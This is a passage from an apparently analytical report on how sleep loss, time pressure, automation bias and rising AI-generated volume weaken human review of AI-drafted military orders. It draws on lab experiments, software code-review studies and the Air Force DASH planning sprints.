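| Pace of operations | Average sleep in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Low | 7.8 hours |
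| Moderate | 6.0 hours |
| High | 3.9 hours |

The officers estimated that their units had spent nearly half of the deployment at the high pace. About 80 percent had never received a briefing on a sleep plan, although Army policy required units to have one. Half said their units had rarely or never tried to enforce sleep schedules. These figures rely on memory, and they don't isolate staff officers because the respondents were on an infantry course. They suggest that sleep is shortest when operations move fastest, which is also when there is the least time for review.

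### Handling messages after two nights awake

The study closest to staff paperwork, Angus and Heslegrave's *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance* (1985), kept 12 University of Toronto students awake and working for 54 hours in a Canadian defense laboratory. Each student played an operations duty officer in a brigade-level command post. She read messages about a battle as they came in, answered questions about them, moved pins on a map and filed written summaries that she would need later. Between messages she took short tests of reasoning, arithmetic, coding and attention.

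The students handled messages more slowly during the first night, held steady through the next day and slowed sharply during the second night. Logical reasoning fell to 57 percent of its starting level after one night and to 26 percent after two. Across the tests, Angus and Heslegrave put the loss at about 30 percent on the first night and 60 percent on the second. These losses were larger than earlier studies had found, and the researchers attributed the difference to keeping the students busy almost all the time. The students reported feeling more tired in the middle of a work session than just after a short break.

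In tests they could take at their own pace, the students got less done but made few extra mistakes. But in a listening test that played tones at a fixed rate, their correct detections fell to 66 percent of the starting level after one night and 38 percent after two.

If checking claims slows down as much as those tests did, the six reviewers who could check 180 claims in an hour would check 126 after one night awake and 72 after two. Coverage of a 400-claim order would fall from 45 percent to 18 percent after the second night. These estimates assume the reviewers slow down to stay accurate. If the order has to go out on time, they may instead keep up their pace and miss more errors, as the students did with the tones. Deadlines can also affect checking by rested people.

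Researchers at Walter Reed saw a similar slowdown in a 72-hour experiment. Volunteers repeated a set of tests every hour, which took half an hour at the start and the full hour by the end. Belenky and colleagues estimated that useful mental work fell by about 25 percent for each day without sleep.

Angus and Heslegrave's students were not trained officers, and the paper gives how long they spent on messages but not how many of their answers were wrong. In a later study, *Effects of Fatigue on Simulation-Based Team Decision Making Performance* (2004), Barnes, Coovert and colleagues had ten three-person teams of Air Force officers play eight simulated air missions from about 6 p.m. to 11 a.m. Each team's score reflected enemy losses minus its own.

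Barnes and colleagues concluded that scores fell by about 0.8 points for each unit of time awake, but their preliminary report is hard to interpret. It describes a decline but gives the effect as a positive number, and it doesn't give the usual range of scores. Its 231 observations also appear to be 77 team scores counted once for each of three members, which could make the result look more certain than it is. The study is some evidence that fatigue hurts teams of officers, but it has little bearing on how they check documents.

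Sleep loss may affect some kinds of review more than others. Miller and colleagues describe a 2000 review by Harrison and Horne, who concluded that sleep-deprived leaders may still manage complex tasks that follow rules but do worse when they have to replan, weigh competing demands or find creative solutions. If the same holds for staff work, a tired officer could still check a grid reference, only more slowly, but might struggle to see why a scheme of maneuver won't work.

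### Tired people who checked more carefully

One experiment seems to show the opposite. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, tested how sleep-deprived people use a machine's advice. At the Berlin Institute of Technology, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that controlled oxygen, pressure and other conditions in a cabin. When something broke, an alarm went off and an automated aid named the fault. The students could accept this diagnosis or check it first by opening the relevant gauges and graphs. For half of them, the aid also carried out the steps to manage the fault once they confirmed.

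Every student did one session by day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the students worked with the aid only in the middle three. The researchers warned them that the aid was reliable but not perfect. It gave the right diagnosis 36 times in a row across the two sessions, then a wrong one at the end of the second session's fourth block.

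| | Day | Night, over 20 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Average time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |

The sleepy students were less prone to automation bias. Among the students who encountered the failure during the day, those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened on average 61.5 percent of the readings needed to check it, while those who caught the error had opened all of them. Reichenbach and colleagues suggested that the sleepy students knew they were impaired and made an extra effort to compensate, or that checking helped them stay awake.

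The students rated the night session as harder, and the effort slowed their responses to a secondary task. Those with the more automated aid also had more trouble at night when they had to work without it again. The result on the wrong diagnosis comes from one error per person and two groups of 16. An exact statistical test on those counts shows that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 percent of the time.

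The students' situation was much like an unplanned fire mission. An alarm told them to act, and the warning light stayed red if they ordered the wrong repair. Checking took about 23 seconds a fault, so the six faults in a block took little more than two minutes out of 40. The researchers thought that the extra care might appear only when the overall workload is fairly low. A reviewer with a 400-claim order has far more to check and no warning light to show that an error remains. The students had also been awake for 20 to 24 hours, while Banderet and colleagues saw performance decline in most teams after 30 to 36 hours.

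None of these studies measured how well staff officers find errors in documents after losing sleep. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by planting errors, such as a reversed phase line, in a set of draft orders and having officers review them when rested, after one night awake, and after several nights of four hours' sleep. They would count the errors caught and record whether each officer opened the higher headquarters' order. Tired officers would open it more often if the Berlin result carries over, but less often if sleep loss affects review as it affected preplanning at Natick, especially when others were calling them on the radio.

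## Experiments on checking machine advice under time pressure

Rested people also accept wrong advice from machines, and a deadline can make them do it more often. Researchers have measured this with a simulated control room, pictures of aircraft and logic puzzles. They planted the wrong advice, so they could count how often people followed it. None of these tasks involved reading an order, so the results apply to staff work only as far as each task resembles it.

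### Opening the right readings and missing the error

The Berlin laboratory that ran the sleep-loss experiment also used its simulated life-support system to study rested people. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to find faults in the system and split them into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault without help. Each of the other three used a different version of the automated aid. The first version only named the fault, the second also listed the steps for managing it, and the third carried out those steps once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

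The students had no deadline, but a counter showed how long each fault had lasted, and two side tasks competed for their attention. As in the sleep-loss experiment, the researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong. It was right 18 times in a row and wrong the 19th. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 ordered the wrong repair. Without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to recognize that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

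To find out what people had taken in, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 other students. They stopped the simulation just after the student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had accepted it, five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five couldn't report them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. Only one student had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

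An officer who has just read the phase line "Amber" in the draft could make the same mistake, glancing at "Cobalt" in the division's order and seeing "Amber". A computer log can show that someone opened the order at 4:10 a.m., but not whether they noticed which phase line came first.

The aid still improved accuracy. Students with the aid diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults correctly and 57 percent of them got the last one right, which works out to about 98 percent overall. The group without an aid diagnosed about 91 percent correctly during the same blocks. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports a similar trade-off in air traffic control, where people were more accurate with a correct aid than with none but made more errors with a wrong one.

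An agent that drafts well can reduce the number of errors in issued orders even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a staff makes eight errors in an order and its reviewers catch half, so four go out. If an agent makes four errors and reviewers catch only a quarter of them, three go out. Whether a headquarters gains depends on the agent's error rate, the reviewers' vigilance, and how dangerous the remaining errors are.

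### Seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft with some identifying features hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, the person answered and then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

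People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they could. With AI advice, the rate was 19 percent for those who had heard the least about AI, 29 percent in the middle of the range and 22 percent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But these figures include changes from wrong to right, so they don't measure error. People also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but difficulty combined the time limit with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the time limit.

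A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), did count errors. It gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, a careful person could work out the answer from the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong in those rounds, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the others, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

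The paper's headline figures are lower, at 3.9 and 9.0 percent. They appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The civilian figure is based on 1,592 rounds, about the number 702 people would produce in five rounds each if the AI gave advice in 45 percent of rounds. The finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time has the same problem, because it probably counts people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and so had nothing to change.

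Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more discerning. The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 percent for the civilians, who were close to guessing and so had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, but they couldn't assign people to West Point at random, and they surveyed the civilians three years before the cadets. Training is therefore a plausible explanation, but the study can't confirm it.

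The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). The paper treats this as good judgment, and in real life it often would be, but in the experiment the "tested" source was right no more often than the other. If a headquarters tells its officers that an agent has passed its tests, they may check its drafts less carefully, whether or not the tests covered the kind of document they are reviewing.

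### A minute for each puzzle

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared the same task with and without a deadline, which neither aircraft study did. In the main experiment, 316 people recruited online spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a written list of rules to each alien's symptoms. Some saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when the time was up, though they could carry on. An AI suggested the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent.

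Some participants saw the suggestion together with the puzzle. Others answered first and could then revise. A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of the three arrangements. A best answer scored 1 and a second-best answer scored 0.5.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first, no timer | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
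| Advice shown first, timer | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, timer | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |
| No AI, no timer | 86 | 0.66 | n/a |
| No AI, timer | 44 | 0.51 | n/a |

When people saw the advice first, the timer made them much more likely to accept bad suggestions. Swaroop and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, and people stop sooner when time is short. An officer reviewing a draft is in much the same position, because the draft contains an answer before the officer has formed one.

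The average scores are more favorable to the AI. Under the timer, people who saw advice first did almost as well as people without a timer, and far better than people who had no AI. Most suggestions were good, so accepting them quickly usually worked. But an average score is a poor way to judge an order, because a few dozen correct paragraphs don't make up for sending a company to the wrong hill.

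The deadline had a less clear effect in the researchers' first experiment, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. They accepted bad advice 51 percent of the time without the timer and 56 percent with it, a difference that could be chance. After working against the timer, people kept working fast when it was removed. If officers behave the same way, a section that learns to skim during a busy week may keep skimming in a quiet one.

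Of these tasks, the puzzles are the most like checking a claim in an order, because people had to read text and apply rules to facts. But everything they needed was on one screen. An officer checking a fuel estimate has to find the supply record first, which makes it more tempting to accept the draft.

### Less checking as the aid proves reliable

Someone who works with a reliable aid gets little reward for checking it. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which each correct answer raises the user's trust, so the user puts less effort into checking. When nothing goes wrong, the user cuts back further, and is paying the least attention when the aid finally fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) also attributes such complacency to a long run of good performance before the first failure. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which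 Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The Berlin results support only part of this. Students who had no bad experience with the aid trusted it more as the session went on. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, though they kept opening about 93 percent of the essential ones. However, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make the second group of students more likely to accept a wrong one. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 accepted it after twenty. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't show that trust built up over two hours made students accept more errors.

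This evidence comes from alarms and gauges, and two features of staff work could make the problem worse. The students learned of a wrong repair from a warning light, but an officer who passes a wrong fuel figure may never hear about it, and so has nothing to prompt more careful checking. Checking also took the students more effort for some faults than others. They opened 97.6 percent of the essential readings when there were only two, but completed 91.1 percent of the steps when they also had to test the system. Reviewers are therefore likely to stop checking claims that need a recalculation before they stop checking claims they can look up.

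### Rare errors

People miss rare errors more often than common ones, even when no machine advises them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and know it mainly from people who search images, such as security staff looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. A screener who almost never finds a weapon comes to expect none, spends less time on each image, and wants stronger evidence before stopping anyone. As a result, the screener raises fewer false alarms but misses a larger share of the weapons.

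A good drafting agent would put reviewers in the same position. If one claim in a hundred is wrong and a reviewer checks 30 claims an hour, the reviewer will find no errors in about three hours out of four, even if they miss nothing. After a week of this, it would be natural to assume a doubtful figure is probably fine.

Wrong advice was far more common than that in the aircraft and puzzle experiments. About half the aircraft advice was wrong, and two in five puzzle suggestions were wrong or second-best. If the prevalence effect applies to documents, officers reviewing an order would miss a larger share of errors than these participants did.

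It is uncertain how strongly the X-ray screening result applies to documents. A weapon can be anywhere in an X-ray, so the screener has to decide when to stop looking. A reviewer can check the claims in an order one by one, which makes it harder to stop early, at least if the reviewer has to write down the value from the source and not just tick a box. Skimming an order for anything odd is much more like searching an X-ray.

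### Fluent text

An agent's clean prose lacks the sloppy sentences that would make a busy executive officer look harder at a paragraph. Readers then go through the wrong sentences as quickly as the right ones. The Berlin students who caught the error slowed down, while those who opened the same readings and missed it did not.

These experiments don't test this mechanism because none of them varied how well the advice was written. The advice was a short label, such as the name of a fault or a medicine. Cases from real documents are suggestive. Horowitz and Kahn note that the programming forum Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT because so many contained subtle errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches.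 Officials accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong.

The Post Office software didn't use AI, and its figures were convincing because they came from an official system, not because of their style. In a headquarters, an agent's annex would be convincing for both reasons, because it is well written and uses the right template. The nearest military example is the inverted phase lines in the brigade officers' AI drafts. Such cases show that plausible documents can mislead people, but not how often or how much the wording contributes.

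### What helps, and what it costs

In the puzzle experiment, answering before seeing the advice reduced acceptance of wrong advice under the timer from 59 to 44 percent, but raised the time per puzzle from 41 to 55 seconds. An officer can't write a whole order before reading the agent's draft, but can first open the division's order and note where each battalion should stop.

The extra time matters when reviewers already have too little. In the earlier example, six reviewers could check 180 of an order's 400 claims in an hour. If deciding first took a third longer, as it did with the puzzles, they would check 134. If one claim in a hundred is wrong and the acceptance rates from the puzzles hold, they would catch about 0.74 errors by reading the draft first and about 0.75 by deciding first. The extra care only makes up for the lost coverage. Deciding first is therefore sensible for a short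 list that reviewers can finish, such as phase lines and timings, but not for covering a whole order.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice also helps some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into those who often accepted bad advice and those who seldom did. On hard puzzles under the timer, answering first raised the first group's score from about 55 to 70 percent, while the second group got slower without a clear gain. People's habits stayed fairly stable from the first half of the session to the second, so a chief of staff could use a short test with planted errors to find which reviewers need the slower method. However, an expert who has worked hard on an answer may then pay less attention to correct advice.

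In the second Berlin experiment, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had already seen it fail accepted the diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The students who had seen it fail opened 97.4 percent of the essential readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, and the researchers found no significant difference in how long the two groups took. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it continued to be right, but they did not check it any less.

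That comparison matters for training because all the students had heard that the aid could be wrong, and the warning alone did not protect many of them from its errors. A unit could have its officers review drafts with known errors before an exercise, then show them what they missed. The Berlin effect lasted through a session of at most two hours, so the unit would have to test whether it lasts through a month of operations.

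Another approach is to remove the reward for approving quickly. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a similar simulation in which the most automated aid waited a fixed time before acting, so that the user could veto it. People with this aid spent more time checking than people with a less automated one, but time pressure also differed between the groups, which confounds the comparison. A headquarters could copy the idea by fixing the time an order goes out, so that nobody gains by signing early, but it would lose some of the speed it wanted from the agent.

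Army doctrine relies most on accountability as a remedy, but road accidents give some reason to doubt that it works. American drivers are generally responsible for their cars even when driver-assistance software is steering. Yet the US road safety regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot played an apparent role, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a movie and had ignored several warnings. Tesla made its alerts more prominent in late 2023, and the regulator opened a new investigation a few months later. Drivers have a strong reason to stay alert because their own lives are at stake. A named validator has less at stake personally but, unlike a driver, can be made to show their work.

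### Procedures that favor the machine or the human

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that an organization can build deference to automation into its procedures. They contrast two air defense systems. Army doctrine and training for Patriot missiles favored the automated system, while Navy doctrine and training for the AEGIS combat system favored the human operator.

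People have made fatal mistakes both by accepting wrong machine advice and by rejecting correct advice. In 2003, Patriot batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. An automated aid had made a mistake, and Horowitz and Kahn write that the established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the AEGIS system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Teaching officers to distrust machines would replace one kind of error with another. A staff that rewrites every correct annex also has less time to fix the wrong ones.

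The default for a staff product is what happens to it when review time runs out. If an order goes out at six unless someone objects, a reviewer who hasn't finished has in effect approved the agent's draft. If the order can't go out until someone has confirmed the phase lines, an unfinished review delays the operation. A commander could reasonably choose different rules for a daily fragmentary order and a river crossing.

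Interface design matters even for highly trained users. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita draw their evidence for this from airline pilots, not soldiers. They compare Airbus and Boeing, whose cockpits follow different philosophies of automation, and conclude that neither is free of risk. They call for consistency, so that people who know one version of a system aren't surprised by the next. Staff tools are far from consistent because personnel can build their own agents. Two annexes of the same order could come from agents that present figures, sources and uncertainties in entirely different ways.

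## Software code review after AI doubled the output

The control-room and puzzle experiments lasted a few hours, and the researchers chose how many errors to plant. Software companies provide evidence over a longer period. Many of their developers now have AI agents write code, which the developers still have to review. The companies' systems log each change and its reviews, so researchers can measure how reviewing changed as output grew.

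### A company that set out to double its output

A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits with a description. Colleagues read it, comment on it and approve or reject it. After approval, the developer merges it into the shared code. If the change causes problems, someone can revert it, which restores the earlier version.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using the AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Output had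 been flat before developers started using AI, so they probably weren't speeding up already.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output barely moved when the officer announced the target, rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI tools, and kept rising with use. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. The rest of the increase was part of a company-wide rise that they couldn't attribute to AI.

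| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers therefore received more pull requests, and longer ones. Across the company, the number of requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the number of requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The earlier calculation of review time assumed a fixed number of reviewers, but here the load on each reviewer rose even though more people were reviewing.

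For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. People commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100, so they did more reviewing than before even though they covered a smaller share. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Most of the extra reviews were silent approvals, in which the reviewer wrote nothing. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but they look the same in the log as reviewers who skimmed it. Similarly, the Berlin logs didn't show whether students had taken in the readings they opened.

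Reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. He et al. compared requests to merge code by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written requests drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge. Reviewers' attention fell for all code, whether a person or AI had written it.

The added load made some requests take longer. At the worst point, in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged requests took more than about 66 hours from start to finish. That figure later fell, mainly because more requests skipped human review. Among requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the surge. A headquarters has much less room to let work wait, because its orders have deadlines.

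### What a flat revert rate can and can't show

The company's own figures show few problems. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests never merged rose from 9 to 15 percent. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that neither measure captures defects, outages or code that is hard to maintain.

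The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer had grown to 1.4 times their earlier number and pull requests to 1.8 times. A team that once had 10 reverts in 1,000 pull requests would now have 14 in 1,800, so its revert rate would fall from 1 percent to 0.8 percent while it undid 40 percent more changes. A division commander would care more about the number of bad orders that reached the battalions than about their share of all orders.

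Bug fixes per developer grew even faster, by a factor of 2.6. The fixes may have repaired old faults that developers finally had time for or new ones that AI had introduced, and the researchers had no records that could show which. They also checked whether developers had to return to their own AI-written code. Within a week of merging it, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature there, by almost the same margin. The similar increases suggest that developers returned more because they were busier than because the code was faulty.

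Several explanations fit a flat revert rate. The reviewers may have kept up, with AI tools covering what people no longer read. The best evidence on such tools is a benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. AI reviewers received the original change without being told that it contained a bug. In its first five comments, the best one named the bug for 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, and for 64.2 percent of those that the original review had missed and people discovered only later.

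AI reviewers performed up to 25.5 percent worse on a large company's private code, partly because more of its bugs were impossible to spot without knowledge of the wider project. They also did worse on large, mixed changes, and some trusted misleading descriptions of the code. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody found. The company's AI reviewers were working from mid-2025, when models were weaker. The best result on the benchmark rose from 47.7 to 71.9 percent in five months of 2026.

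Automated tests may also have stopped the errors. If a test fails, the developer fixes the code before merging it, so the error never appears in the revert count. The company's figures would then be better evidence about its tests than about its reviewers.

Or the errors may not have surfaced yet. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides undoing the change is easier than fixing it. A security hole or a miscalculation in a rarely used function can go unnoticed for much longer than the study lasted.

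### Counting the fixes that come later

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, counted repairs instead of reverts. They took pull requests from popular open-source projects, mostly from the first half of 2025, and looked for changes that fixed them within 30 days. Human annotators checked a sample of these matches, and an AI model that agreed well with them judged the rest. They found that 3.68 percent of agents' changes needed a fix, compared with 2.34 percent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. Half of the fixes came in the first week.

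More than 96 percent of the agents' changes needed no fix within the month, so a reviewer who approved them all would nearly always have been right. The extra volume makes the small difference between human and agent fix rates matter more. If a team replaced 100 human changes with 209 by agents and these rates held, the expected number of fixes would rise from 2.3 to 7.7.

More review was not clearly associated with fewer fixes. Across all the projects, the agents' changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than those that didn't. But within a project, changes with ten times as many review comments and other review events had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, probably because difficult changes attract both more discussion and more bugs. A chief of staff who counts comments on a draft annex may likewise be measuring how hard the annex was to write rather than how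 well anyone checked it.

However, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, reports that people reverted changes by one agent, Claude Code, 32 percent less often than human changes. For all three agents it compared, the agent made the last change to a file before a human bug fix less often than chance would predict. The bug-fix comparison is based only on which change came last, and developers may give agents the safer jobs. Whether agents write buggier code than people remains unsettled, and the answer probably depends on the job.

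The evidence that reviewers are overloaded is more consistent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests by agents, though maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a trace. At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51 percent in a year, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell (Adams, Banga and colleagues, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026).

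Meta responded by letting software approve changes that it scored as low-risk. The system has approved and merged more than 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But Meta had picked them because they looked safe, so they would probably have caused less trouble under any kind of review. Meta can at least trace incidents to particular changes, and it requires human review of changes from any automated source that has caused an incident in the past 60 days. A headquarters that wanted to score its orders this way would need a similar record of which orders had failed and why.

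### How an operation order differs from code

The largest difference is that a computer can test code automatically before anyone depends on it. Meta tests each change this way and then releases it in stages, so faults show up on a small scale first. A headquarters can't run an operation order before soldiers carry it out. Software can check some of the order's claims, such as whether a grid reference lies inside a unit's boundary, and a simulation can play out the plan against an enemy that its designers imagined. The nearest equivalent of a full test is a war game or a rehearsal, and both are slow. If tests kept the software company's revert rate flat, a headquarters that drafts with agents shouldn't expect the same result.

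Code is also easier to undo than an order. A developer can often restore yesterday's version in minutes, with little harm done. A staff can correct an order with a fragmentary order, but this gets harder as units act on the original. If the staff finds the reversed phase lines before issuing the order, it only has to retype two words, but no correction can undo the harm once 1st Battalion has advanced into its own artillery's fire.

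Software faults can stay hidden for years, whereas a wrong boundary or an impossible timing in a military order usually comes to light within a day or two, when units rehearse or move. In principle, a staff could therefore learn quickly which kinds of error its agents make, but the feedback is hard to interpret. A developer can rerun a program and watch it fail, but nobody can rerun a battle to find out whether an attack failed because of the order, the weather or the enemy. A bad order can also succeed because the enemy withdrew. Some staff products are never tested, such as a plan for a counterattack that doesn't come.

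An ordinary software bug affects whoever happens to run into it, but an enemy looks for errors in staff work to exploit them. Hackers also search for security holes, but most bugs are of no use to them. If two battalions misunderstand their shared boundary, the mistake may look small on paper, but an enemy who finds the gap between them will push through it. A headquarters also has to expect deliberate deception. The misleading descriptions that the AI reviewers accepted were honest mistakes, whereas an enemy who knows that agents draft a division's estimates has a reason to feed them false reports.

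Of the four points, three make the military case harder and the speed of feedback makes it somewhat easier. Other features of an order also help the reviewer. A battalion commander who is told to advance in the wrong direction will call and ask, whereas a computer does exactly what the code tells it. An order has readers who must act on it, but a merged code change may never have a human reader. Most orders also expire within days, so their errors don't pile up as they can in code that developers keep building on. The exception is the running estimate, which can carry an old mistake into every new order.

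The Army already requires people to explain orders to each other. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies, after finding fewer human review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI help. If nobody could explain how it worked, its development would stop until someone could. The proposal is untested, but a chief of staff could try it with little effort by picking one annex from each order and asking the officer responsible to explain the choices in it, such as why the guns fire where they do.

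## The Air Force planning experiments at Nellis, 2025

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in which software proposed battle plans and people worked on similar problems without it. The software was far faster, and in the third experiment the Air Force rated the best tool's plans much higher than the people's. Some writers cite that result as a reason to shrink headquarters, but the Air Force has published almost nothing about how long it takes a person to check such plans.

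The Air Force calls these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, a battle laboratory at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, hosted them in Las Vegas at an unclassified level so that companies and allies could take part. The participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. For them, a course of action (COA) might be a bomber's route to a target, with the tankers and jammers that support it, which is much smaller than a brigade's plan for a day's operation. Each sprint tested one of the 52 command and control decisions in the Air Force's Transformational Model, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

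### DASH-1: similar error rates, more answers

The first sprint took two weeks in April 2025. Four companies and a team of the laboratory's programmers built tools for deciding which actions, such as striking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one, are possible, permissible and desirable in a given situation. US and Canadian battle managers ran a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software.

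Henley (2025), writing for an Air Force public affairs office, reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the average decision time fell to about a seventh. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and found three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge said its errors were "on par with human error". If he meant the error rate, the software also produced about three times as many invalid solutions as people did.

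These figures came from an initial analysis, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The crews did the run without the software before the run with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

In the second sprint, in July, six companies and a military team had two weeks to build tools that pick the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. The choices included aircraft, Army missile defenses, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. The developers watched crews do the job without help and then tested their tools with battle managers, often sitting beside them. In the final demonstrations, the Air Force compared people working alone with people using the software.

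Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the sprints, told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the software at 400 times as fast per plan. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster, and one battle manager said the process took about ten minutes without software. These figures can't all measure the same thing, and the Air Force hasn't explained how they fit together.

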